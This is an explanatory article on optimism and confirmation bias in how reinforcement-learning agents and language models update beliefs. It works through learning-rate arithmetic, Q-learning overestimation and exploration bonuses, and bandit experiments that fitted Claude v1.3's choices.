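# Optimism bias in the belief updating of machine-learning agents: evidence and measurement

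## What optimism bias in belief updating means

Optimism bias in belief updating is the tendency to give good news more weight than equally informative bad news. Psychologists and economists first studied it in people. More recently, researchers have looked for it in machine-learning agents, both large language models and reinforcement-learning agents, which use rewards to learn what actions to take.

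Suppose a software agent rates a plan 60% likely to work. It runs a test and gets a result that is twice as probable if the plan works as if it fails. It then runs a second test and gets a result that is twice as probable if the plan fails as if it works. The two results cancel, so the agent should return to 60%. Instead it ends at 68%, because it gave the favourable result full weight and discounted the unfavourable one.

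An agent has an optimism bias in updating if it gives evidence for the better outcome more weight than equally strong evidence against it. Discounting bad news is sometimes correct. If the agent knew that the second test is often wrong, the second result was weaker evidence than the first, and 68% may be a good answer. Updating too little in both directions is a different bias, which economists call conservatism. An agent that gave both results half their due weight would go from 60% up to 68% and back down to 60%. The two biases can occur together. *Managing Self-Confidence* found in experiments that people judging their own abilities overweighted positive feedback relative to negative and also updated too little overall. Both tendencies were much weaker in a control experiment where the subjects' egos were not at stake.

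That control is needed because asymmetric updating is optimism only if it depends on whether the news is good or bad, and an agent might update asymmetrically for other reasons. Coutts (2017) found that people gave bad news more weight than good news, but he found the same asymmetry when the news was neither good nor bad. He warned against attributing departures from Bayes' rule to psychological motives.

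### Choices and stated probabilities

Researchers measure the asymmetry in two ways, which *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* compares. The first is to infer beliefs from choices, usually with a bandit task. In this task, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", an agent chooses repeatedly between options whose payout probabilities it has to learn. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, gave such a task to Claude v1.3, an early language model from Anthropic. The prompt described four casinos with two slot machines each, every machine paying either half a dollar or nothing, and the model visited each casino 24 times. The researchers then searched for the learning parameters that best explained the sequence of choices and payouts, without asking the model what it thought of any machine. If an agent keeps playing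 a machine that has just paid nothing, for instance, the best-fitting parameters will tend to include a low sensitivity to losses.

In the other tradition, a researcher asks the subject for a probability, supplies some news, and asks for the probability again. In the human version, which Garrett and Sharot (2023) used in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, participants estimate how likely a life event is to happen to them, see how often it happens to people like them, and then estimate again. Psychologists still dispute whether the uneven revisions seen in this task amount to a bias. The same steps work with a language model. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes one such test, EvolveCast, in which a model forecasts an event before and after seeing a news item. However, the news comes from a search, and nobody controls which outcome it favors, so the test does not provide the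 matched good and bad news needed for a comparison.

### The arithmetic of revision

Each tradition has its own rule for how a belief should move. Studies of choice mostly use the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error

The prediction error is the outcome received minus the outcome expected, and the learning rate is the fraction of that error by which the estimate moves. If an agent expects 0.50 from a machine, the machine pays 1, and the learning rate is 0.2, the new estimate is 0.50 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Psychologists call this update rule the Rescorla–Wagner model. Schubert and colleagues allowed for asymmetry by using two learning rates, one for outcomes better than expected and one for outcomes worse than expected. They called the updating optimistic when the first is larger.

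An agent with learning rates of 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones raises its estimate from 0.50 to 0.65 after a win, then lowers it to 0.585 after a loss. An agent with a rate of 0.2 for both goes from 0.50 to 0.60 to 0.48. Its estimate does not return to 0.50 because a constant learning rate gives the latest outcome the most weight. If the loss had come first, it would have ended at 0.52. An ideal learner with no prior knowledge of the machine would move a third of the way towards the first outcome, a quarter of the way towards the second and a fifth of the way towards the third, so a win and a loss would cancel out. The agent with unequal rates ends above 0.50 in either order, and over many trials its estimate settles above the machine's true payout.

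That is not necessarily a mistake, because an estimate can be too high and still lead to good choices. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* uses the term "positivity bias" for a larger learning rate after positive outcomes. In its simulations, agents with more of this bias picked the better option more often.

For stated probabilities the standard is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

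new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 60% is 3 to 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* defines a likelihood as the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the data. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the plan, multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 3:2 × 2:1 = 3:1, or 75%, after the first test, and 3:1 × 1:2 = 3:2, or 60% again, after the second.

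Taking logarithms of the odds turns the multiplication into addition. A result twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false then adds one bit to the log-odds, whatever the agent believed beforehand (Arbital, *Bayes' rule*). In percentages, the same result causes a larger change near 50% than near 0% or 100%. It moves 50% to 67%, but 89% only to 94%. Dividing the agent's change in log-odds by the change Bayes' rule prescribes therefore gives a fair measure of the weight it put on a piece of news. The agent that ended at 68% gave the good result a weight of 1 and the bad result a weight of one half.

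### Other things called optimism

Optimism most commonly means a forecast that is too favorable. Psychologists speak of unrealistic optimism when people underestimate their chances of illness or accident and overestimate their chances of professional success. Asymmetric updating, which means revising a belief more on good news than on bad, is instead a bias in how beliefs change. Garrett and Sharot regard it as a core mechanism behind unrealistic optimism. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* simulated agents with different degrees of built-in optimism, and the more optimistic ones also updated this way, while the pessimistic ones revised more on bad news. But a forecast can be too favorable for many other reasons, most obviously a bad starting assumption.

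Overconfidence is also about level. An agent is overconfident if it predicts success more often than success occurs, for example by giving itself an 80% chance on each of a hundred tasks and completing sixty. Such an agent may still give too much weight to bad news. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared how a language model revised its confidence after receiving advice with how an ideal Bayesian would. When the advice contradicted the model's first answer, and the model could not see that answer, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have, compared with 1.095 times when the advice agreed. If being wrong is bad news, a model that was overconfident in its initial choices showed the opposite of an optimistic asymmetry.

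Reinforcement learning uses "optimism" in two further senses. In one, designers sometimes build in optimism on purpose to make an agent explore. An agent that always plays the slot machine with the highest estimate may never find out that a neglected one is better, so the designer adds a bonus to the estimates of machines the agent has rarely tried. If a familiar machine has an estimate of 0.60 and a bonus of 0.05, and an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 0.50 and a bonus of 0.20, the agent plays the unfamiliar one because its total is higher (0.70 against 0.65). The agent's estimate of that machine is still 0.50. The bonus affects only what the agent does, and it shrinks as the agent gathers experience. Someone who saw only the agent's choices could easily mistake the bonus for a belief.

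Value estimates can also come out too high without the algorithm giving extra weight to good outcomes. Many learning algorithms, including Q-learning, judge a situation by the highest estimated value among the available actions. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 0.6 three times out of four, so it averages 0.55. The algorithm then uses this inflated value to update its estimates for earlier situations.

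### The same forecast by two routes

A single forecast is therefore a poor guide to how an agent updates. For example, two agents might assess the same plan and see the same test results. The results arrive in pairs, one favourable and one unfavourable, each as strong as the tests in the first example. Agent A starts at 80% and updates exactly by Bayes' rule. Agent B starts at 50% and gives favourable results full weight but unfavourable ones half weight.

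| Pairs of results seen | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 59% |
| 2 | 80% | 67% |
| 3 | 80% | 74% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |

After four pairs, both agents forecast 80%. If 50% was the reasonable starting point, both forecasts are equally too high, but only B has an optimism bias in updating. One more favourable result would not tell the agents apart, since both would rise to 89%, but an unfavourable one would lower A to 67% and B only to 74%. More balanced evidence would also separate them. After ten pairs, A would still forecast 80%, while B would forecast 97%. Detecting the bias therefore requires the forecast before the news, the forecast after it, and an independent estimate of how strong the news was.

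### What counts as a belief in a machine

Here, an outcome is good if the task or reward makes it the one to aim for, and a belief is a quantity that represents how likely or valuable something is and changes with evidence. A machine can therefore show optimism bias without hoping for anything. Even in people, measuring the bias does not depend on introspection. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* notes that people who revised their beliefs in a biased way were not aware of it.

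With a language model, the quantity measured may simply be the probability it outputs when prompted, which is convenient but a little crude. *Hearsay or Fact?* lists ways in which such answers can go wrong, including sticking to round numbers and collapsing onto the extremes. A model that answers in steps of ten points may show no revision where a finer scale would have shown a small one. Interpreting a revision also depends on whether a higher number means a better or worse outcome. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), the model estimated a patient's risk, so good news should have lowered its estimate. The estimate moved more on signs of worsening than on matched signs of improvement, which could reflect pessimism or a tendency to revise upwards whatever the number represents.

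*Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* gives the standard account, in which an agent estimates the expected value of each option and updates these estimates as outcomes come in. Such an agent may have no probabilities to state. A programmer can sometimes read the values directly from its memory. Otherwise, researchers have to infer them from the agent's choices, which requires an assumption about how values turn into choices. Schubert and colleagues used the common "softmax" rule, in which a parameter sets how strongly the agent favours the option with the higher value. If the agent values one option at 0.55 and the other at 0.50, it chooses the higher-valued option 56% of the time with a parameter of 5, and 92% of the time with a parameter of 50. The same choices can therefore imply rather different beliefs, depending on the parameter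 researchers assume.

It also matters where the learning happens. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a neural network, outcomes change the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, so the agent keeps what it has learned. In-context learning does not change the weights. In the casino experiment, each payout became another line in the prompt, and the model's next choice could reflect it because the model read a longer history. Deleting that history would return the model to its starting state.

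One agent can learn in both ways. Besides the language model, Schubert and colleagues studied small networks whose weights they had trained to earn more reward on many slot-machine tasks. They then froze the weights and gave the networks further tasks, which the networks had to learn from the history alone. Such a meta-trained agent has, in effect, acquired a way of learning during its training. The learning rates that researchers fit to its choices describe this acquired way of learning, not the step size with which the training algorithm adjusted the weights. A training algorithm that treats gains and losses alike could therefore still produce an agent that learns more from one than from the other.

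## Learning rules that produce optimistic estimates

A short calculation shows how far above the true payout an agent's estimate settles when it learns more from wins than from losses. Suppose a machine pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing, and the agent keeps playing it. Let V be the agent's estimate, a⁺ its learning rate after a win and a⁻ its learning rate after a loss. A win raises the estimate by a⁺(1 − V), and a loss lowers it by a⁻V. The estimate stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall:

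p × a⁺(1 − V) = (1 − p) × a⁻V

Solving for V gives the long-run estimate:

V = a⁺p / (a⁺p + a⁻(1 − p))

For a machine that pays half the time, learning rates of 0.4 for wins and 0.1 for losses give an estimate of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8. The estimate hovers there because, at that point, a win adds 0.08 and a loss subtracts 0.08. If an agent starts at 0.5, its average estimate is within 0.02 of this wrong value after ten plays. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, derived a more general version of this formula and pointed out that the result depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Rates of 0.04 and 0.01 also lead to 0.8, but more slowly and with less fluctuation.

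In terms of odds, the learner's estimate settles at the true odds of a win multiplied by a⁺/a⁻, so a 4:1 ratio turns even odds into 4 to 1. At the ratio of nearly 9:1 that Schubert and colleagues fitted to a language model's choices, the estimated probability of a win on the same machine would settle at about 0.90. More experience does not correct the error. A Bayesian learner does converge on the true payout. Its learning rates fall over time but stay equal for wins and losses, as Godara (2025) notes in *Bias or Optimality?*.

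### When the distortion pays

Whether this distortion helps an agent choose between machines depends on how well the machines pay. The table shows three agents' long-run estimates for four machines.

| True payout | Equal rates | 4:1 in favour of wins | 4:1 in favour of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

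The optimistic agent estimates a difference of 0.19 between the two poor machines, when the true difference is 0.10. For the two rich machines, the estimated difference shrinks to 0.03 because no estimate can rise above 1. If the agent chooses by the softmax rule with a parameter of 5, and fluctuations in the estimates are ignored, it picks the better of the poor machines 72% of the time and the better of the rich ones 54% of the time. An agent with equal learning rates picks the better machine 62% of the time in both pairs.

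In *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes* (2010), Cazé and van der Meer simulated agents on these same two pairs. The agent that learned more from gains did best on the poor pair, and the agent that learned more from losses did best on the rich pair. This conference abstract was not peer reviewed, but Cazé and van der Meer published a fuller analysis in 2013, and Lefebvre and colleagues later found the same pattern in their own simulations. According to the 2013 analysis, optimism helps when both options give a reward less than half the time, and pessimism helps when both give a reward more than half the time.

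The size of the asymmetry matters too. By the formula, a ratio of r enlarges small differences only between payouts below 1/(1 + √r), which is one third for a ratio of 4:1. A 4:1 agent values machines that pay 0.40 and 0.45 at 0.73 and 0.77, closer together than they really are, even though both pay less than one half. Only a much milder optimism would separate them better than equal learning rates do.

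Lefebvre and colleagues focused mainly on agents that see what both options paid. They compared pure optimism, which gives more weight to good news about either option, with confirmation bias, which gives more weight to good news about the chosen option and bad news about the rejected one. Pure optimism again helped with poor options and hurt with rich ones. Confirmation bias helped with both because it raises the estimate of the option the agent usually picks and lowers the estimate of the other. When the options paid 0.65 and 0.35, an agent with learning rates of 0.35 for confirming news and 0.15 for disconfirming news came to value the better option at about 0.8 and chose it more often than an unbiased agent did.

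Too much of this bias is harmful. When the researchers changed the learning rates to 0.45 and 0.05, some agents settled on the worse machine and kept reinforcing that choice, even though they saw both machines' payouts every time. For agents that always pick the machine with the higher estimate, Lefebvre and colleagues calculated that this happens only when the larger learning rate divided by the smaller exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the square root of the odds ratio, which is the better machine's odds of paying out divided by the worse machine's. It is 1.5 for machines with payout probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 9 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so strong confirmation bias is most harmful when the probabilities are close.

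The gains were modest and depended on noise in the agent's choices. At three increasing noise levels, agents with confirmation bias earned 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% more than agents that averaged the payouts they had seen. Without noise, the averaging agents earned about 0.2% more. The comparison somewhat favours the biased agents, because the researchers gave them the best pair of learning rates for each noise level. Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased agent with less noisy choices could do just as well, so a programmer who can reduce the noise through the softmax parameter has little need to bias the estimates.

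Most bandit tasks show only the chosen option's payout, and the long-run formula is unreliable for these tasks. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) let populations of 1,000 agents evolve for 200 generations. In each generation the agents played 160 trials, after which the worst 5% left no descendants and the best 5% left two each. The researchers repeated this 100 times per environment. In environments with stable payouts, a higher learning rate for good surprises evolved every time, except when the machines paid 45% and 95% of the time, where pessimism evolved in 64% of the runs.

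One of the environments in which optimistic agents always won had machines that paid out 25% and 75% of the time. By the formula, any asymmetry should bring the estimates for these two machines closer together; a 4:1 ratio gives 0.57 and 0.92, a gap of 0.35 instead of 0.50. But the formula holds only if the agent keeps sampling both machines, and a successful agent soon stops playing the worse one. Lefebvre and colleagues observed in their own simulations that the estimate for the neglected machine then moves only slowly from its starting value, so optimism mostly inflates the estimate for the better machine. This probably explains much of Hoxha and colleagues' result as well.

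Optimism is also less useful when payouts change. In the simulations in *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, agents in a stable environment tended to earn more with a low learning rate for bad surprises, while agents in a changing environment earned more with a high one. A run of losses is often the first sign that a good option has turned bad, so an agent that gives losses little weight will be slow to detect the change.

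These advantages do not make the estimates accurate. The review *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* concludes that the bias produces over-optimistic expectations about both making the right choice and the reward that follows. An agent that values a fair coin flip at 0.8 may choose well between coins, but its estimate is too high if read as a probability.

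### Algorithms with asymmetry built in

Designers sometimes want unequal learning rates, for example to control an agent's attitude to risk. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ortega, 2021) describes a rule that Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed for this in 2002. A parameter κ, between −1 and 1, sets the agent's sensitivity to risk. The agent multiplies positive prediction errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ, so κ = −0.6 gives positive errors four times the weight of negative ones, and κ = 0.6 gives the reverse.

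This changes the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose each agent can choose between a certain payment of 0.5 and a coin flip for 1 or nothing. Both value the certain payment at 0.5, because once the estimate is right there are no more surprises to weigh. The optimistic agent values the coin flip at 0.8 and gambles, while the pessimistic agent values it at 0.2 and takes the certain payment. People seem to differ in a similar way. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* cites a 2012 experiment by Niv and colleagues in which participants with a larger learning rate for bad surprises behaved more cautiously. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) generalised the approach by applying a utility function to the prediction error, so that the weight can depend on the size of a surprise as well as its sign. It also proved that the resulting version of Q-learning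 converges.

The value of 0.8 in such an agent is better understood as what the gamble is worth to the agent than as a forecast of its average payout. Whether it counts as optimism bias depends on how the number is used. Researchers also interpret the same equation differently. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), which credits the equation to Mihatsch and Neuneier, treats a higher learning rate for negative errors as greater sensitivity to losses.

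Cooperation is another reason for asymmetry. When several agents learn at once without seeing each other's actions, a partner's action may be the cause of a bad result. Suppose a robot earns 1 if it and its partner lift a box together, 0 if it lifts alone, and 0.6 if it waits. While the partner is still experimenting and lifts half the time, lifting earns only 0.5 on average, so with equal learning rates each robot would learn to wait. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat introduced in 2007, uses a smaller learning rate when a result is worse than expected. If that rate is a quarter of the rate for better results, each robot values lifting at 0.8 and keeps trying it, which gives its partner a reason to continue until both lift reliably and earn 1.

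The rule relies on the failures being temporary. If the box slips half the time however well the robots cooperate, they will still value lifting at 0.8 and keep earning 0.5 when they could earn 0.6. Neither robot can easily tell from rewards alone whether a lift failed because of its partner's mistake or because the box is slippery.

Distributional reinforcement learning uses asymmetry to learn the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average. One method keeps many estimates of the same option, each with its own ratio of learning rates. For the coin flip, estimates with ratios of 1:4, 1:1 and 4:1 settle at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. For the certain payment, all three settle at 0.5. The agent can therefore judge how variable the payout is from the spread between the estimates. In a common variant, each estimate moves by a fixed step however large the surprise, and the estimates settle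 at quantiles, the levels below which given fractions of the returns fall.

An agent of this kind usually bases its choices on the average of its estimates, which is 0.5 for the coin flip. A researcher who found only the component at 0.8 might conclude that the agent was optimistic, even though a pessimistic component at 0.2 balances it. Evidence of asymmetry in any one part of a network can mislead in the same way.

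### Overestimates from taking the maximum

Q-learning takes the highest of several noisy estimates, which inflates values even when updating is symmetric. The effect grows with the number of actions. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and each estimate contains independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 1.54 on average. It would average 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

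Thrun and Schwartz analysed this problem in 1993 for n equally good actions whose estimates have errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The highest estimate is then too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. Q-learning multiplies this error by the discount factor γ, the weight it gives to rewards one step later, and adds it to the estimate for the preceding action. With ten actions, errors of up to 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, each update adds about 0.07. If every later situation has the same problem, the error accumulates as updates carry it back to earlier actions, and can reach about 0.74.

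If the inflation raises every action's value equally, the agent still ranks the actions in the same order. It can lead to bad decisions when some estimates are noisier than others, because the agent then favours actions that lead to situations whose values it has estimated poorly.

Van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) removes the upward bias by keeping two sets of estimates, learned from different experience. The agent uses one set to pick the best action and the other to value it. In the example with ten worthless actions, the chosen action's estimate in the first set still averages 1.54, but its estimate in the second set averages 0 because the noise in the two sets is independent.

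When actions differ in value, however, double Q-learning tends to underestimate the highest value. Suppose one action is worth 0.55 and another 0.45, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The ordinary maximum averages 0.575, which is 0.025 too high. The double estimate averages 0.525, which is 0.025 too low, because a quarter of the time the worse action has the higher estimate in the first set, and the second set's estimate of that action is correct on average.

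Later algorithms for deep reinforcement learning build on this idea. In 2016 van Hasselt, Guez and Silver adapted it to neural networks that play Atari games, and found that it reduced overestimation and improved scores. TD3, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced in 2018, trains two value networks and uses the lower of their two estimates. This helps avoid inflated values but introduces some pessimism. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, goes further for agents that learn only from recorded data. It lowers the values of actions that are rare in the recordings, because such an agent cannot try an overrated action and find out that it is bad.

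Many reinforcement learning methods for training language models, including PPO and GRPO, adjust the probabilities of sampled answers directly and do not take a maximum over estimated action values, so this source of inflation does not arise in the same form. It returns if someone generates ten answers, scores them with a noisy judge and keeps the one with the highest score, because that score will on average be too high.

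Maximisation and asymmetric updating inflate estimates under different conditions. Unequal learning rates will inflate an agent's estimate even if it has only one action and so nothing to maximise over. More data reduces the bias from maximisation but not the bias from asymmetric updating. If each of the ten estimates averages a hundred times as many observations, the noise falls to a tenth and the expected maximum falls from 1.54 to 0.15, but an agent with 4:1 learning rates still values a fair coin flip at 0.8.

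### Optimism chosen for exploration

UCB1, a standard formula for exploration bonuses, adds √(2 ln t / n) to the estimate for a machine, where t is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays of that machine. After 1,000 plays, the bonus is 1.18 for a machine the agent has tried 10 times and 0.17 for one it has tried 500 times.

Overestimates produced by an exploration bonus tend to correct themselves, because an agent that overrates an option will try it and learn its actual value. Some designers get a similar effect without a bonus by starting every estimate high. If an agent starts with an estimate of 1 for a fair coin flip that pays 1 or 0, and uses a learning rate of 0.2 for both outcomes, its estimate will fall to 0.55 on average after ten plays. Its early forecasts are far too favourable, even though it weights good and bad outcomes equally.

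In a task with many steps, the added optimism can enter the value estimates. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) combines two forms of optimism. Its algorithm adds a bonus to the reward for uncertain actions, and each update carries the bonus back to earlier situations. Bonuses alone can make the estimates grow without limit, so the algorithm also plans as if each action had some chance of leading to an imaginary "heaven", a state that gives the maximum reward forever. This chance is larger for less familiar actions.

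If the maximum reward is 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, heaven is worth 10. The algorithm then values an unfamiliar action at 7 if its ordinary estimate, including the bonus, is 4 and its chance of heaven is 50%. A poorly explored action with an absurd estimate of 100 and a 99% chance of heaven is valued at 10.9, so the imaginary state also limits the effect of large bonuses. Both the chance of heaven and the bonus shrink with experience. Moulin and colleagues prove that, in problems with a suitable linear structure, the agent's total shortfall against the best fixed policy grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The average shortfall per step therefore approaches zero, which would not be guaranteed if the agent simply ignored bad news.

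### An optimistic disposition in simulation

In active inference, an agent uses approximate Bayesian inference to infer the state of its world from its observations, then picks actions that it expects to bring preferred or informative observations. In *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy gave each agent a level of optimism between 0 and 1, defined as its belief that it was in an "optimistic" rather than a "pessimistic" state. In the optimistic state, the agent treats signals of good outcomes as more precise, so it revises its beliefs more after good news. This asymmetry was largest at an optimism level of 0.9.

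These revisions follow from inference with a distorted model of the evidence, without separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. Two agents could therefore show the same uneven revisions, one because it weighs evidence unequally and the other because it misjudges how reliable the evidence is. An experimenter could try to tell these causes apart by stating how reliable each piece of news is. If the asymmetry disappeared, a mistaken assumption about reliability would be the more likely cause.

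The simulated asymmetry is weak evidence that any real agent updates this way, because the researchers built it in. They also tried a range of values for the precision of the signals to find those that best reproduced earlier findings in people, so the similarity to healthy volunteers at a level of 0.9, and to patients with depression at 0.5, is not an independent test. Fisher and colleagues say that they have not fitted the model to data. The simulation does show that one built-in disposition is enough to produce the pattern.

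A further experiment gave results that are harder to predict. The agents played 60 rounds in which they could choose an arm that won or lost $4, choose an arm that won or lost $1, or sit out. An agent with an optimism of 0.1 tried both arms, lost, and then sat out the remaining rounds. An agent at 0.7 won the most, settling on the $4 arm and never sitting out, while the most optimistic agents began to lose more. The 0.7 optimum applies to a game in which playing was worthwhile. If both arms had lost money on average, the best policy would have been to sit out, and the pessimistic agent would have learned to do so first.

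## Slot-machine experiments with language models and trained agents

To estimate a language model's learning rates from its choices, researchers have mostly borrowed experiments that psychologists first ran on people.

### The human experiments

Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017) ran the experiment that later studies copied most closely, reported in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*. They asked 50 people to choose repeatedly between two abstract symbols, each of which paid €0.50 or nothing. Each of the four pairs of symbols came up 24 times. In one pair both symbols paid 25% of the time, in another both paid 75% of the time, and in the other two pairs one symbol paid 25% of the time and the other 75%. The participants had to learn these odds by trial and error.

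The researchers fitted the delta rule to each person's choices, once with a single learning rate and once with separate rates for good and bad surprises. On average, the version with two rates fit the choices better, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. The rates were 0.36 for good surprises and 0.22 for bad ones. In a second group of 35 people, the bad outcome was losing €0.50 instead of receiving nothing, and the rates were 0.45 and 0.18. The asymmetry therefore did not depend on the bad outcome being the absence of a reward.

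These averages combine two kinds of learner. In the first group, the single-rate version better described exactly half the participants. The other half had average learning rates of 0.27 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.04 for worse-than-expected ones, so they hardly learned from disappointments. When one symbol was better, the two halves chose it about equally often, 74% and 78% of the time. But when both symbols paid 25% of the time, the asymmetric learners settled on a favourite and chose it 73% of the time, compared with about 62% for the others. This difference is visible in the raw choices, although a habit of repeating earlier choices would also produce it.

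Lefebvre and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. In the striatum, a region involved in processing rewards, the signal that tracked prediction errors was stronger in people with a larger asymmetry. This is some evidence that the fitted rates reflect a real difference between people. But every win in this task was also a positive surprise, so the researchers could not tell whether the signal was responding to the win or the surprise.

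They also pointed out that participants saw only the payout of the symbol they chose, so good news about a symbol always confirmed that the choice was right. People might have learned more from good news either because it was good or because it confirmed their choice.

*Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* summarises four experiments from 2020 in which Valérian Chambon and colleagues separated these explanations. Participants chose freely in some trials, while in forced-choice trials the experimenters picked the option and participants only saw the outcome. The asymmetry appeared only after free choices. It was present whether rewards were rare or common, and whether people chose by pressing a button or by holding still. When people also saw what the rejected option would have paid, the asymmetry reversed for that option, and they learned more from its bad results than from its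 good ones. *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices*, a summary from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, suggests that people interpret events differently depending on how much control they think they have.

The review *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* reports similar asymmetries across contexts and species, which made it natural to look for them in machines.

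### Claude v1.3 in the casinos

Schubert and colleagues adapted the 2017 experiment into a text-based casino task. The four casinos had the same payout probabilities as the four pairs of symbols in the original. The researchers labelled the machines with random letters, and Claude v1.3 chose a machine by filling in its letter at the end of each prompt. They ran the full 96-visit sequence 50 times.

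They set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero, so Claude always gave its most probable answer. The softmax rule in the fitted equations still treats choices as partly random. Because Claude's choices were not random, this apparent noise reflects whatever the equations fail to capture.

To fit the equations, the researchers set the starting estimate for every machine to the average payout and went through Claude's choices in order. For each choice, they used a candidate set of parameters to calculate the probability of Claude playing the machine it chose. After each payout, they updated that machine's estimate with the delta rule. They selected the parameters that made the whole sequence of choices most probable, with a mild penalty for extreme values.

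For example, suppose Claude plays Machine R, wins, plays it again and loses, while the other machine in the casino is untried. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and start both machines at 0.5. With learning rates of 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones, the estimate for R rises to 0.94 and then falls to 0.84. With a softmax parameter of 5, the probability of playing R a third time is 85%. With a rate of 0.5 for both kinds of surprise, the estimate rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.38, and the probability is 35%. If Claude stays with R, that choice is evidence for the unequal rates, and the fit adds up such evidence over 96 choices.

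An extra parameter nearly always improves a fit a little, so the comparison between one rate and two includes a penalty for the second rate. With 96 choices, the two-rate model scores better only if it makes Claude's behaviour about ten times as probable as the one-rate model does. It did score better, with an average probability of 0.93 of being the better description.

The fitted rates were 0.87 after good surprises and 0.10 after bad ones. An agent that learns this way is slow to give up on a machine that has paid out once. One win raises its estimate from 0.5 to 0.94, and it then takes six losses in a row to bring the estimate back below 0.5.

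If an agent with these rates keeps playing a machine that wins 25% of the time, the long-run formula gives an average estimate of 0.87 × 0.25 / (0.87 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75), or about 0.74, so the agent values the machine as if it won 74% of the time. For a machine that wins 75% of the time, the average estimate is 96%, so a true difference of 50 percentage points shrinks to 22. These figures are calculated from the equation. Claude was not asked for its own estimates, which might have been quite different.

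Claude still improved during the task. The average reward it missed by not playing the best machine fell from 0.09 on the first visit to a casino to 0.05 on the last, and the human participants improved similarly.

Schubert and colleagues describe the human asymmetry as similar but less pronounced, which is true of the averages. But the half of the 2017 participants who learned asymmetrically had a ratio of nearly 7 to 1 between their learning rates, not far from Claude's ratio of nearly 9 to 1. By the formula, they would value the 25% machine at 69%. Claude's choices look more like those of this half of the participants than like an exaggerated version of the average person's.

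### Rejected machines and other people's choices

The second experiment followed the design of Chambon and colleagues. Claude visited one casino at a time, in blocks of 40 visits, and each play won or lost a point. In half the blocks the two machines won 90% and 60% of the time, and in the others 40% and 10%. Half of the blocks also included counterfactual feedback, a line showing what Claude "would have earned" on the other machine. The researchers ran the set of 16 blocks 24 times.

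Claude used the counterfactual feedback. The reward it was still missing at the end of a block was 0.07 without this feedback and 0.02 with it. The researchers fitted four learning rates, one each for good and bad surprises from the chosen machine and from the rejected one. Claude again learned more from good surprises for the chosen machine, but it learned more from bad surprises for the rejected machine, as people had. A simpler model with two learning rates, one for results that supported the choice and one for results that went against it, described the behaviour better, with an average probability of 0.92.

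Claude therefore showed confirmation bias rather than pure optimism, which would favour good news about either machine. The asymmetry in the first experiment could also be confirmation bias, since Claude saw results only for the machines it had played. This makes "optimism bias" a doubtful name for either result, although Schubert and colleagues use it for the chosen machine.

The third experiment tested whether the model learns differently from good and bad surprises only when it makes the choice itself. Claude played 40 times in each mixed block, and in another 40 visits the prompt reported that "someone else played" a machine and what that player received. These forced-choice trials sampled both machines equally. For Claude's own choices, the fitted learning rates were 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. For other people's results, a single learning rate fit better than two.

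The evidence for that last finding is weaker than for the others. The version with a single rate for forced choices had an average probability of 0.77. If a second rate had not improved the fit, the penalty for the extra rate would have given the simpler version a probability of about 0.94 in every run, assuming that each fit covered the 240 free choices in a run's mixed blocks. The second rate must therefore have improved the fit in some runs, and Claude may still have been modestly asymmetric in how it used other people's results.

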